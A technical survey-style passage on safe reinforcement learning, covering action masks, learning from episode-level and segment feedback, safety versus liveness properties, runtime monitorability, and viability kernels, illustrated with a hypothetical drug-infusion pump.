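The method can store one bit for each part of a formula instead of the whole history, however long the run, because whether a formula is true now depends only on the current facts and on which parts of it were true one step earlier. The agent learns in a larger process that adds these bits to the original state and removes the forbidden actions. Varricchione and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for this process is also optimal among all policies that obey the mask, including those that use the entire history. The number of added features grows linearly with the length of the formulas, but the number of states can grow exponentially. Shielding, an earlier method, turns rules about future behaviour into an automaton whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the rules. Every shield has an equivalent mask if the mask can use the same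 information.

These formulas cannot express every rule that a finite automaton can check. For example, no formula can permit a dose of 2 only after an even number of earlier 2s unless the designer supplies that parity as a fact.

The guarantee also assumes that at least one action is always available, and the designer has to turn the safety rule into permissions for single actions. This can take careful thought, as in the example of a hot water tank that must never be empty or reach 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The mask permits opening the valve only at 93 litres or less, because three seconds of full inflow then bring the tank to at most 99. It permits closing the valve only at 4 litres or more. Opening the valve at 95 litres is therefore a bad step, although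 the tank is not yet too full. A judge who condemns only overflowing tanks would not label this step bad at that moment. A shield derives these permissions automatically, but it needs a model of the environment.

In one experiment, a robot served snacks and drinks at a party. It was not allowed to give alcohol to children or serve a guest the same kind of thing twice, but it had no memory of whom it had served. A robot that learned from extra rewards for obeying the rules broke them a median of 164.5 times. A robot whose forbidden actions were masked could not break them, and it learned to complete its deliveries sooner. Varricchione and colleagues attribute this to the robot having fewer actions to try.

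### What each kind of label reveals

Suppose the pump gives 2,0,2,2,1,0. With step labels, the learner knows that the fifth dose was wrong, because the pump gave 1 after 2,2. If the learner is told only that the whole episode was harmful, it knows that at least one of the six state-dose pairs it visited is bad, but not which. Working out which step was wrong is the credit problem. A verdict of "harmless" avoids this problem because it means that none of the pairs is bad.

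A learner that may submit hypothetical transcripts can solve the credit problem by asking about shorter and shorter parts of the condemned history. If it halves the possibilities each time, it needs three questions to find the first bad dose among six, and ten to find it among a thousand. Most of the theory concerns a learner that lacks this option and receives only one answer per episode, about what it actually did.

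One practical response is to train a model to estimate how much each part of a trajectory contributes to its label. Low and Kumar do this with trajectories labelled safe or unsafe, then optimise a policy against the model. In their experiments, the policy satisfied complex constraints that depended on the past. *TraCeS* (2025) also learns the contribution of each time step from sparse labels on whole trajectories. Most of the theorems, however, are about rewards.

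### When the learner sees only a total

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, assume that the learner sees every state and action in an episode but only the sum of the rewards. Each episode therefore gives one linear equation in the step rewards. If the rewards for steps x and y sum to 1, those for y and z sum to 1, and those for x and z sum to 0, then the reward for y is 1 and the other two are 0. Real totals are noisy, so the learner estimates the step rewards by least squares. It then chooses a policy with a high estimated value, adding a bonus for policies whose value is still uncertain.

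With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and K episodes, the regret of this method is at most of order SAH√K, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the learner knows the transition probabilities. The method is computationally intractable. A tractable variant, which acts on a randomly drawn plausible reward function, has regret of order (SA)^(3/2)·H√K, or S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K if it must also learn the transitions. In all three cases the average regret per episode shrinks at the rate 1/√K.

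Later work strengthened these results. Lancewicki and Mansour (2025), in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, let an adversary choose the losses. With known transitions, they achieve regret of order H²√(SAK), which matches the lower bound. With unknown transitions, their regret is of order H³S√(AK), which grows more slowly with the numbers of states and actions than the earlier bound. Ito, Jamieson and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs*, give algorithms for known transitions whose regret grows as √T against an adversary but only as log T when the losses are random.

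These good rates depend on the learner having a record of what happened. In *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback*, Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026) study a learner that sees only the total reward, not the states or actions. Its regret can still grow as √T, but with a factor exponential in H, which they show is unavoidable. A learner that works with a judge of transcripts avoids this problem because it has the transcripts.

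The pump's judge ordinarily reports only whether an episode contained any bad doses. If it reported how many, the learner could estimate the 27 step labels from these totals.

### When the answer is yes or no

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, study a learner that receives one "good" or "bad" label per episode. They assume that a trajectory τ is labelled "good" with probability μ(w·φ(τ)), where φ(τ) is a known list of features, w is an unknown list of weights, and μ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function. The features may describe the trajectory as a whole, so the model covers judgments that do not break down into steps. Regret is the expected number of "good" labels lost relative to the best policy, and it grows as √N over N episodes. Finding the right policy for each episode may be computationally infeasible.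 If the features are sums over steps and the agent can explore all of them, an efficient algorithm exists, but its regret grows as N^(2/3).

The regret bound also contains a factor √κ, where κ is roughly e^B and B limits the length of w. This factor is large if the judge is reliable. With features of length at most 1, even the best possible trajectory receives a "bad" label with probability at least 1/(1 + e^B). For a judge who condemns such a trajectory only once in a million times, B must be about 13.8, and √κ is then about 1,000. For a judge who never errs, the bound is infinite, so the theorem does not cover this case. An infinite bound doesn't imply that a perfect judge is harder to learn from.

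In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) study feedback that falls between one label per episode and one per step. They divide an episode of H steps into m equal segments. Each step has a reward between −r_max and r_max. For each segment, the learner receives either the noisy sum of the rewards or a yes-or-no label, which is "yes" with probability μ(x), where x is the segment's true total. The learner aims to maximise the underlying reward.

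With yes-or-no labels, their regret bound grows as √K but contains the factor exp(H·r_max/2m). They prove that, for any constant c₀ between 0 and ½ and large enough K, every algorithm has regret of at least order exp((½ − c₀)·H·r_max/m)·√(SAmK) on some problems. The exponential factor is therefore nearly exact in the worst case.

The exponential factor in the regret arises because the sigmoid is almost flat far from zero. Its slope is μ′(x) = 1/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ + 2). If the totals of two policies are near x and differ by a small amount δ, their chances of a "yes" differ by about μ′(x)·δ. The variance of a single label is μ(x)(1 − μ(x)), which also equals μ′(x). The number of labels needed to tell the policies apart is on the order of the variance divided by the squared difference, which is 1/(μ′(x)δ²). For large x, this is about eˣ/δ². Regret grows with the square root of this number, and x can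 be as large as H·r_max/m, so the factor can reach exp(H·r_max/2m).

With H = 100 and r_max = 0.5, dividing the episode into 20 segments gives a factor of exp(1.25), or about 3.5. A single label for the whole episode gives exp(25), or about 72 billion. With 20 segments, each is worth at most 2.5. A segment worth that much gets a "yes" 92% of the time, so a slightly worse one gets noticeably fewer. With a single label, an episode worth 50 and one worth 40 both get a "yes" almost always. Du and colleagues simulated a problem with these values, 9 states and 5 actions over 30,000 episodes, and regret rose steeply as the number of segments fell from 20 to 1.

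With summed feedback, by contrast, neither the regret of their algorithm, of order SA√(HK), nor the lower bound of √(SAHK) depends on the number of segments m, apart from logarithmic factors. More segments give the learner more scores, but each score covers less of the episode. To estimate the value of a whole episode, the learner has to add the scores up, and their noise adds up too.

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends both results to large state spaces where rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The learner can also choose where to cut each episode. Equal segments give the best bound, because the longest segment has the flattest curve and dominates the total.

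The pump has a similar problem even without a sigmoid. Over 99% of random runs of fifty doses are catastrophic, so the verdict on such a run is nearly always the same and carries less than a tenth of a bit of information. A verdict on nine random doses, where the chance of catastrophe is 52%, carries almost a full bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no answer. Shorter segments help here too, but only if the judge also knows what came just before each one. If the pump gives 0,2,2 and then 2,0,0, neither segment looks bad by itself, although the three 2s in a row are catastrophic.

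### Outcome supervision and process supervision

In language model training, outcome supervision scores the final result, while process supervision scores each step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares the two for a learner limited to a fixed set of recorded episodes. With outcome supervision, the learner sees only the total reward for each episode and fits a model of the step rewards to those totals. The model's errors on individual steps may cancel out in the recorded episodes but not when a new policy combines the steps differently.

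They prove that the error in valuing a policy π is at most of order

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of recorded episodes and R is the set of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. C is the largest ratio between how often π reaches a state-action pair at a given step and how often the recorded policy does. Outcome supervision therefore needs more data than process supervision only by a factor polynomial in H.

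Surprisingly, C compares single steps, even though the learner has seen only totals for whole trajectories. Suppose the recorded pump chose its doses at random for 20 steps, and the new policy follows one fixed sequence. That sequence is 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times as likely under the new policy. But with the nine-state memory, each state-dose pair had a chance of at least 1/27 at every step, so C is at most 27. The proof relies on different histories passing through the same state. If the errors made before that state varied a lot, so would the errors in the totals, and the fit would be poor.

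This advantage disappears if the state contains the whole history, because then no two histories share a state. Jia and colleagues point out that this happens in language models when the state is all the text so far. The pump's memory of two doses therefore both turns verdicts on histories into labels for steps and lets the learner combine evidence from different histories.

In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) consider a learner that gathers its own episodes. Their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after about C_cov·H³/ε² episodes, multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the function classes. C_cov measures how widely the visits of different policies spread over states and actions. The function classes must be rich enough to represent the true rewards and values. The number of episodes is within a factor of about H of what a comparable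 algorithm needs when it sees every step's reward. The learner has to estimate rewards and values together, because if it fits the rewards first and explores afterwards, it can get stuck where it gathers no useful data.

Both papers agree with Du and colleagues that totals can be nearly as useful as step rewards. They also agree about yes-or-no answers, though less obviously. Jia and colleagues extend their theorem to preferences, where a person chooses the better of two episodes with a probability given by a sigmoid. Their error bound contains the factor exp(2V_max), where V_max is the largest total reward. Chen and colleagues report no such penalty for preferences, but they keep total rewards between 0 and 1 and include the steepness of the sigmoid in a constant. Rewards in that range don't reach the flat part of the sigmoid unless it is very steep.

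Learning from totals can also take far more episodes than learning from a reward for each step. Chen and colleagues construct problems with only two steps and known transitions, in which the reward is a nonlinear function of d features. About d²/ε² episodes suffice when the learner sees a reward for each step, but any algorithm that sees only the total needs a number exponential in d. Du and colleagues avoid this because their learner treats the reward of each state-action pair as a separate unknown, which makes every total a linear equation in a limited number of unknowns.

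### From lost reward to catastrophe

These theorems all bound lost reward or lost "good" labels, but none bounds the chance of a first catastrophe. If "bad" means catastrophic and the regret is exactly √N, a learner may cause 100 more catastrophes than the best policy in 10,000 episodes. Christiano's protocol would have ended at the first one. A small error in value doesn't rule out catastrophe either. A policy that gives a catastrophic dose in one episode out of 10,000 changes the average number of bad doses per episode by only 0.0001, which is too small to detect with most datasets. Yet over 10,000 episodes, that policy has a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

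These learners also gather data unsafely, because they find out which steps are bad by taking them. Even a method that turns outcomes into step scores has this problem. Jia and colleagues show that a learner can score an action by its advantage, which is how much better the average outcome is when a fixed policy continues after that action than when the policy chooses the action itself. Estimating the advantage requires trial runs from each action, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a patient.

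The analysis of how much a label reveals still applies to hypothetical transcripts, because it does not depend on anyone having carried them out. A learner that is allowed to submit them can keep them short enough for the verdict to be uncertain, and can work out which steps are to blame before its first real episode. For the pump, asking about each of the 27 possible runs of three doses reveals every step label. But the learner has to know beforehand that two doses of memory are enough, because no finite number of verdicts could exclude a rule that depends on earlier doses.

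## Which catastrophes show up in a finite history

Whether a judge labels whole histories or single steps, it can only read a finite record, and some failures never show in one. A pump that gives a dose of 0 forever never overdoses anyone, and at every step it could still start treating the patient at the next one. If the patient needed the drug, the pump has failed, but a doctor could not tell this from the log on any day.

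### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists met this problem in programs meant to run forever, such as operating systems. They describe a requirement as the set of all acceptable runs, where a run is an infinite history. Leslie Lamport distinguished informally between safety properties, under which nothing bad ever happens, and liveness properties, under which something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider made the distinction exact in *Defining Liveness* (1985). Let P be a requirement, w a run, w[..i] its first i steps, h a finite history and v an infinite continuation.

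P is a safety property if: for every w ∉ P there is an i such that, for every v, w[..i]v ∉ P

P is a liveness property if: for every h there is a v such that hv ∈ P

A violation of a safety property happens at a definite step. The history up to that step is a bad prefix, a finite history that no continuation can make acceptable. A liveness property has no bad prefixes. Alpern and Schneider argue that no broader definition of liveness makes sense, because a finite history that rules out every good ending is itself something bad. A requirement with such a history is therefore at least partly a safety property.

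For the pump, "no overdose" is a safety property, because an overdose occurs as soon as a dose takes the sum of the last three above 4, and later doses can't undo it. "The patient eventually gets a dose of 2" is a liveness property, because the next dose could be a 2 whatever the log contains. "The patient gets a dose of 2 within ten steps" is a safety property, because each of the 1,024 possible ten-dose logs without a 2 is a bad prefix.

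| Requirement | Can a finite log refute it? | Can a finite log confirm it? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overdose | Yes | No | Safety |
| A dose of 2 eventually | No | Yes | Liveness |
| A dose of 2 within ten steps | Yes | Yes | Safety |
| A dose of 2 infinitely often | No | No | Liveness |
| No overdose, and a dose of 2 eventually | Yes | No | Neither |

The good thing in a liveness property need not be a single event. The fourth row, for example, requires a dose of 2 infinitely often. The opposite requirement, "a dose of 2 only finitely often", is also a liveness property, so after any finite log the pump could still go on to satisfy either one. Manolios and Trefler (2003) classify a similar pair among their examples in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*.

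### Splitting a requirement in two

The last row of the table mixes the two types, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every requirement is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

To prove this, let P̄, the closure of P, be the set of all runs that have no bad prefix. It contains P because a run in P is an acceptable continuation of each of its own prefixes. P̄ is a safety property because any run outside it has a bad prefix, and every run with that prefix is also outside P̄. Let L be the set of all runs that are in P or outside P̄. A run in both P̄ and L must be in P, so P = P̄ ∩ L.

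It remains to show that L is a liveness property, meaning that every finite history h has a continuation in L. If some continuation of h is in P, that continuation is also in L. If none is, h is a bad prefix, so all its continuations are outside P̄ and therefore in L.

The word "closure" comes from topology, which Alpern and Schneider used to find the result. Two runs are close if they share a long prefix. A set is closed if it contains every run that its members approach arbitrarily closely, and dense if its members come arbitrarily close to every run. The safety properties are exactly the closed sets, and the liveness properties are exactly the dense ones. For example, a pump can give its first dose of 2 at step 10, 100 or 1,000, and these runs come ever closer to the run of endless 0s. They all satisfy "eventually a dose of 2", but the run of endless 0s does not, so this requirement is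 not closed. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) proved the decomposition in a different way and checked the proof by computer.

The closure of "no overdose, and a dose of 2 eventually" is "no overdose", because any log without an overdose can continue with 0,0,2 and then 0s forever. L contains the runs that satisfy the requirement, plus the runs with an overdose. Since every overdose includes a 2, L is "a dose of 2 eventually".

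### What a judge of finite histories leaves out

If a judge must never condemn a history that could still turn out acceptable, the judge can condemn only bad prefixes. A judge who condemns all of them passes exactly the runs in P̄, the closure of the requirement P. This includes the runs in P̄ that violate P, which for the pump are the runs with no overdose that also never contain a dose of 2. A doctor who condemns the pump after ten doses without a 2 has changed the requirement, because the eleventh dose might have been a 2.

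Christiano's model mostly avoids this gap because its episodes end, and a finished transcript has no continuation to wait for. The reward, which is separate in the model, also already penalises a pump that gives too little. The gap arises for an agent that runs without end.

A judge of bad prefixes can be built mechanically from many specifications. In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1986) start from a Büchi automaton, a finite automaton that reads infinite sequences and accepts those that take it through marked states infinitely often. They delete every state that has no path to a marked state, and mark all the others. The new automaton accepts exactly the closure and gets stuck at the first bad prefix, which is when the judge should condemn the history.

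The designer has to build this judge for the whole requirement, because a second theorem of Alpern and Schneider's makes it risky to hand the parts to separate judges. Whenever there are at least two possible states, every requirement is also the intersection of two liveness properties. "No overdose" is the intersection of these two:

- there is no overdose, or from some point on the pump gives only 0s;
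- there is no overdose, or from some point on the pump gives only 1s.

A run can't end in both endless 0s and endless 1s, so the two requirements together forbid every overdose. But neither requirement has a bad prefix on its own, so if a hospital gave each one to a different judge of finite histories, neither judge could condemn the pump, even after 2,2,2.

Favourable verdicts have the same problem. Amjad and colleagues discuss an example in which two requirements are each undecided at the start, although at least one is certain to hold. For the pump, these could be "a dose of 2 eventually" and "a dose other than 2 eventually". Amjad and colleagues avoid the problem by combining the sets of histories that settle each part, rather than the answers.

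### Monitorability

Runtime verification studies monitors that watch a system while it runs. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives such a monitor three verdicts: true if the observer knows that the requirement holds, false if the observer knows that it fails, and inconclusive otherwise. According to *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021), a monitor of a safety property can report only violations and inconclusive verdicts. This is right for "no overdose", because a judge who passes a log knows only that no overdose has happened so far. The claim is too strict for "a dose of 2 within ten steps", which a monitor can confirm as soon as a dose of 2 is given within those steps.

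Bollig's definition also allows the observer to know something about the system, which can settle more cases. Suppose the doctor knows that the pump's cartridge is empty and that nobody can refill it. Then no overdose can follow, and a patient who has not yet had a dose of 2 will never get one. The doctor can now recognize neglect from a finite history, because she can rule out the continuations in which the pump later gives that dose.

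Under the common definition, a requirement is monitorable if a definite verdict always remains possible. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) explains this through good, bad and ugly prefixes. Every continuation of a good prefix satisfies the requirement, and no continuation of a bad prefix does. A prefix is ugly if no further finite observation can make it good or bad. "A dose of 2 infinitely often" is not monitorable, because all its prefixes are ugly. All safety properties are monitorable, because a prefix that no finite continuation can make bad is already good. Co-safety properties are also monitorable. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) defines them as those where every satisfying run has a finite prefix that confirms it.

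A property can be monitorable even if the monitor never reaches a verdict. The definition requires only that, after any log, some continuation would lead to a verdict, and that continuation may not happen. For example, "no overdose, and a dose of 2 eventually" is monitorable because three more doses of 2 would refute it after any log. But if the pump gives only 0s, the monitor never reaches a verdict. Even when a violation is certain to show eventually, it may show very late.

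*Ain't No Stopping Us Monitoring Now* (2022) therefore drops the restriction to monitorable requirements. It runs two monitors, one for the closure and one for the largest co-safety property inside the requirement. Together they give every verdict that a finite history allows and report which verdicts have become impossible. For the mixed pump requirement, they could report before the first dose that a favourable verdict is impossible. Neglecting the patient still triggers no alarm, but the designer knows from the start that the lack of an alarm is no evidence of treatment.

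### Stopping the agent in time

A monitor that can stop the system might prevent a catastrophe instead of judging it afterwards. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which policies such a monitor can enforce. The monitor watches each step of a program and halts the program just before a violation, as many firewalls and operating systems do. This design imposes three constraints. The monitor sees only one execution, so the policy must judge each execution by itself. It can't see the future, so it must stop a forbidden execution even if a later step would have made up for the violation. And if it rejects an execution, it must do so after finitely many steps. Policies that meet all three constraints are safety properties, so a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties.

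A monitor that remembers the pump's last two doses can halt it before any overdose, but no halting monitor can make the pump eventually give a 2. Schneider also notes that ruling out additional executions never breaks a policy that a halting monitor can enforce. A monitor that halts the pump at once therefore satisfies any such policy, but it also prevents the whole treatment.

Schneider's first constraint excludes some harms that no single history shows, however long. Suppose the pump's doses must not reveal the patient's diagnosis. The log 1,0,1 reveals it only if the pump would have given different doses to a patient with another diagnosis, which depends on other logs. A judge defined as a function of one history can't express this requirement.

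A monitor can enforce somewhat more if it can hold actions back and insert others. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker study such monitors in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). The monitor simulates the program's actions until the sequence so far is acceptable, then releases it. This enforces every safety property and some liveness properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit", provided that the monitor can decide whether a finite sequence is acceptable and that doing nothing counts as acceptable.

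A monitor could enforce the policy "a pump that does anything must eventually give a dose of 2" by holding back every dose until the pump orders a 2. If the pump never orders one, the patient gets nothing and the policy still holds. This method fails for actions that nobody can fake. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email whose reply the program needs before it can continue. A drug whose effect the pump has to measure would be another.

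### What a learner can guarantee from samples

The limits so far apply to a judge who reads a history, but a learner that knows the requirement perfectly also faces a limit. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, study requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas combine facts about each step with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The learner samples a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities it doesn't know, then must choose a policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, this policy must satisfy the formula with a probability within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on those transition probabilities.

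They prove that a learner can meet this standard in every environment if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide it. Finitary formulas are those that are both safety and co-safety properties. Of the five in the table above, only "a dose of 2 within ten steps" has a yes in both columns and therefore has this guarantee.

This excludes even "never fail". Yang and colleagues explain why with a pair of environments, which can be restated as a pump with two valves, A and B. The pump uses one valve at each step. With a small probability p, the step ends the treatment; otherwise, nothing changes. In one environment, the patient then recovers if the pump used A, but the valve sticks open if it used B. In the other, the outcomes are swapped. The requirement is that no valve ever sticks open.

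A pump that always uses the right valve is certain to satisfy the requirement, and one that always uses the wrong valve is certain to fail eventually, however small p is. For any policy, the chances of success in the two environments add up to 1, because every recovery in one environment would have been a stuck valve in the other. So no policy can do better than 50% in both.

Until the learner has seen a treatment end, its samples look the same in both environments, and N samples contain no ending with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. In that case it can only guess, and in at least one environment it guesses wrong at least half the time. To keep the chance of a wrong policy down to δ, it therefore needs

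N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05, this is about 2,300 samples if p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Any number of samples the learner chooses in advance will be too few if p is small enough.

Unlike in Kosoy's pair of environments, the learner here can fail and restart any number of times, but it still isn't guaranteed to see enough. A judge doesn't help, because verdicts on hypothetical transcripts don't show which valve sticks.

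A fixed horizon removes the difficulty. Suppose the valve must not stick within 1,000 steps, and a 1% loss is acceptable. If p is at least one in 100,000, then 300,000 samples have about a 95% chance of including an ending, which identifies the right valve. If p is smaller, even the wrong valve sticks within 1,000 steps less than 1% of the time, so either choice is good enough. Without a horizon, the second half of this argument fails, because even a tiny risk becomes a certainty if it is repeated forever.

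The proof for other formulas uses the same idea. An endless run of 0s satisfies "no overdose", but after any number of 0s the doses 2,2,2 violate it. The same run violates "a dose of 2 eventually", but after any number of 0s a single 2 satisfies it. Every formula that is not finitary has a run like one of these, which repeats forever even though a different continuation could give the opposite outcome at any point. Yang and colleagues build environments in which a rare transition leads out of the repetition. They also tested several existing algorithms and found that the number of samples needed for a good policy rose steeply as they made this transition rarer.

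The theorem applies to a single guarantee that covers all environments, so it does not rule out every claim that something will never happen. For example, given the rule, the original pump can avoid overdoses forever without taking any samples.

### Continuity, and ways around the theorem

The same researchers later gave a condition that covers numerical scores as well as yes-or-no requirements. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove that an objective is learnable in this sense if it is uniformly continuous, meaning that for every ε there is a number of steps H such that any two runs that agree on their first H steps have scores within ε of each other. The learner can then ignore everything after step H and solve a problem with a fixed horizon. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For a yes-or-no requirement,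 whose score is 0 or 1, uniform continuity means that the first H steps determine the answer, which is the definition of finitary.

Discounting makes "never fail" continuous. Suppose a run scores 1 if it never fails and 1 − 0.99ᵗ if it first fails at step t. The first 459 steps then determine the score to within ε = 0.01. A catastrophe at step 1,000 lowers the score by only about 0.00004, so the learner gets its guarantee by giving late catastrophes almost no weight.

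Other responses to the theorem keep the formula but weaken the guarantee. Yang and colleagues describe one algorithm that works within a time budget and reports how far its policy might be from the best one. The reported distance can be 1, in which case it is uninformative.

Another response is to assume more about the environment. If the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least one in a thousand, about 3,000 samples are enough to identify the right valve with 95% probability. This is a strong assumption to make about catastrophes, because the designer has to know how rare the rarest failure is before anyone has seen it.

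Several algorithms replace the formula with a discounted version. As the parameters of that version approach a limit, its best policy becomes the best policy for the original formula. For some of these methods, a setting short of the limit is close enough. But that setting depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the learner can't determine whether its parameters are close enough.

### Putting a deadline on a liveness requirement

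If a requirement has a deadline, the judge can detect a violation in a finite history. In Schneider's example of access to a shared resource, "nobody waits forever" has no bad prefix, but "nobody waits longer than a fixed maximum" does. For "a dose of 2 within ten steps", the judge can be an automaton with twelve states: ten to count the doses so far without a 2, one for success and one for failure. This requirement is also finitary, so a learning guarantee is possible.

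But the deadline changes what counts as a failure. Every run with a dose of 2 meets some deadline, but no single deadline is late enough for all of them. If the deadline is step ten, a pump that gives its first dose of 2 at step eleven fails, although the patient gets the drug. With a longer deadline, fewer such runs count as failures, but the patient can go longer without the dose, and checking can require more samples.

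Deadlines can also conflict with other requirements. Suppose the patient can request a dose of 2 at any step. The pump can eventually grant every request without an overdose. If it must grant each request at once, three requests in a row force doses of 2, 2, 2, so no safe policy exists. If it can wait one step, it can alternate doses of 2 and 0 and satisfy both requirements, even if a request comes at every step.

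"Every request gets a dose of 2 within two steps" is a safety property, so a judge can condemn every violation. It is not finitary, because a request may come at any time. For the learning guarantee, the designer also has to limit the whole requirement to a fixed period, such as the first 1,000 steps, and do the same for "no overdose". Nothing after that period counts as a violation, so the designer has to decide how long a lifetime to protect and how much risk to accept over it.

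It also matters whether the deadline is counted in steps or in minutes. If it is ten steps, a monitor can prevent a violation by halting the pump after nine doses without a 2. The tenth step never comes, so the pump has not broken the rule, but the patient gets nothing. If the deadline is ten minutes, it can still pass after the pump halts. Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's theory for such cases by separating events that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe. A deadline in minutes protects the patient better because the judge can condemn a pump that has stopped. But an off switch can't enforce it, so someone or something has to be able to give the dose.

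## When the verdict arrives

A doctor reading a pump's log may recognise every overdose in it, but too late to help the patients who received them. Her verdict can save a patient only if it arrives while the pump can still avoid the overdose, and that chance may pass before any dose looks wrong.

### The point of no return

Suppose the pump now has a minimum dose of 1, so it must give 1 or 2 at every step. The judge still condemns any three consecutive doses that sum to more than 4. The pump can run safely forever by repeating 2,1,1, because any three consecutive doses then sum to 4. But if its first two doses are 2,2, the third brings the sum to 5 or 6. The second dose was the mistake, but the judge rightly passes the log 2,2, since nobody has had an overdose yet, and rightly condemns the log only after the third dose.

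The second dose is therefore the point of no return, the visible harm comes with the third, and the verdict comes when the doctor reads the log, perhaps the next morning. The original pump could give 0 after two doses of 2, so its point of no return and its visible harm always fell on the same dose. With the minimum dose, a verdict that arrives between the second and third doses can only limit the harm, by lowering the third dose from 2 to 1.

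A learner that attributes the judge's verdict to the action that triggered it blames the third dose. *Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) proposes penalising an agent only for violations it could still have avoided. The method compares what the agent did with what a known default policy would have done from the same state, under the same chance events. If the default is always to give 1, the second dose of 2 counts as harm because the default would have avoided the overdose, but a third dose of 1 does not because the default would have given it too. The method requires someone to supply a good default policy.

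In medicine the gap between these times can last hours. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) studied the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. They call a state a dead-end if the patient will die whatever treatment follows. By their estimate, 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced the chance of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. Their estimates also showed serious deterioration 4 to 8 hours before clinicians intervened.

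### Working backwards from failure

The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) points out that a controller may stay out of the failure states at each step and still reach a state from which it can no longer avoid them.

The kernel can be computed backwards from the failure states. Let K₀ be the set of all states that have not failed. For any set K, let Pre(K) be the states in which some action is certain to lead into K. Then repeat

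Kₖ₊₁ = Kₖ ∩ Pre(Kₖ)

The set Kₖ contains the states from which the agent can stay safe for k more steps. For the pump with a minimum dose, a state is again the last two doses, and K₀ has seven states: 0,0; 0,1; 0,2; 1,1; 1,2; 2,1 and 2,2. The first round removes 2,2, because both possible doses lead to an overdose. The second round removes nothing, because after 0,2 the pump can avoid 2,2 by giving 1 and moving to 2,1. The recursion then stops, and the kernel is the remaining six states.

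With finitely many states, the recursion always stops, because each round removes at least one state or changes nothing. Wang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the sets also shrink to the kernel in continuous problems. They assume that the set of safe states is closed, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and the next-state probabilities vary continuously with the state and action.

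Some doomed states take many rounds to remove. A car at 100 kilometres per hour that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs about 48 metres to stop. If it starts to brake just inside that distance from a wall, it will hit the wall almost three and a half seconds later. A computer that makes ten decisions a second must look about 35 steps ahead to recognise that the crash is unavoidable.

The kernel also corrects the step labels. Under the judge's verdicts, the pump has the same four bad pairs of state and dose as before. The kernel replaces the two that start from 2,2 with a single pair, a dose of 2 after 0,2. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) calls the pairs that lead out of the kernel the critical set. A pump that avoids these three pairs never reaches 2,2, so its choice of dose there doesn't matter.

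Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019), in *A Learnable Safety Measure*, go further and count how many actions keep the agent in the kernel. For the pump, the count is two after 1,1, one after 0,2 and zero after 2,2. A count of one is a useful warning, because the agent cannot recover if its next action is wrong. Heim and colleagues show how an agent can learn the count by trial, but it learns partly by failing, and they can guarantee safety only once it has finished learning.

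When outcomes depend on chance, a state can be outside the kernel without being a dead-end. Suppose a nurse notices the log 2,2 half the time and unplugs the pump before the third dose. The state 2,2 is still outside the kernel because no action is certain to prevent an overdose, but it is not a dead-end because an overdose is not certain either. Fatemi and colleagues measure such cases by scoring each death −1 and everything else 0. With no discounting, the best achievable score after a treatment is the negative of the lowest achievable probability of death. That probability is 1 in a dead-end and would be 1/2 after 2,2. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead builds the uncertainty into the kernel by excluding states where failure within a fixed horizon is unavoidable with high probability.

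### What the learner can still change

| When the verdict arrives | What the learner can still change | A pump that would begin with 2,2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any real dose, on imagined histories | The whole policy | The learner gives up this opening before treating anyone |
| Before each dose takes effect | That dose | The judge stops the third dose, but the only alternative is also an overdose |
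| Right after each dose | The next dose | The patient already has 5 or 6 units |
| Some doses later | Doses after the verdict | The pump may have given further overdoses |
| At the end of the episode | Later episodes | The treatment is over |

The patient is saved only in the first row, because this judge condemns nothing until the history contains an overdose. A judge who condemned any step out of the kernel could also save the patient in the second row by blocking the second dose, but she would have to know what the pump can do next.

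### Verdicts on imagined behaviour

As Kosoy's pair of environments showed, a learner cannot work out from verdicts on hypothetical transcripts alone which of its actions lead to the condemned outcomes. Someone also has to provide that knowledge.

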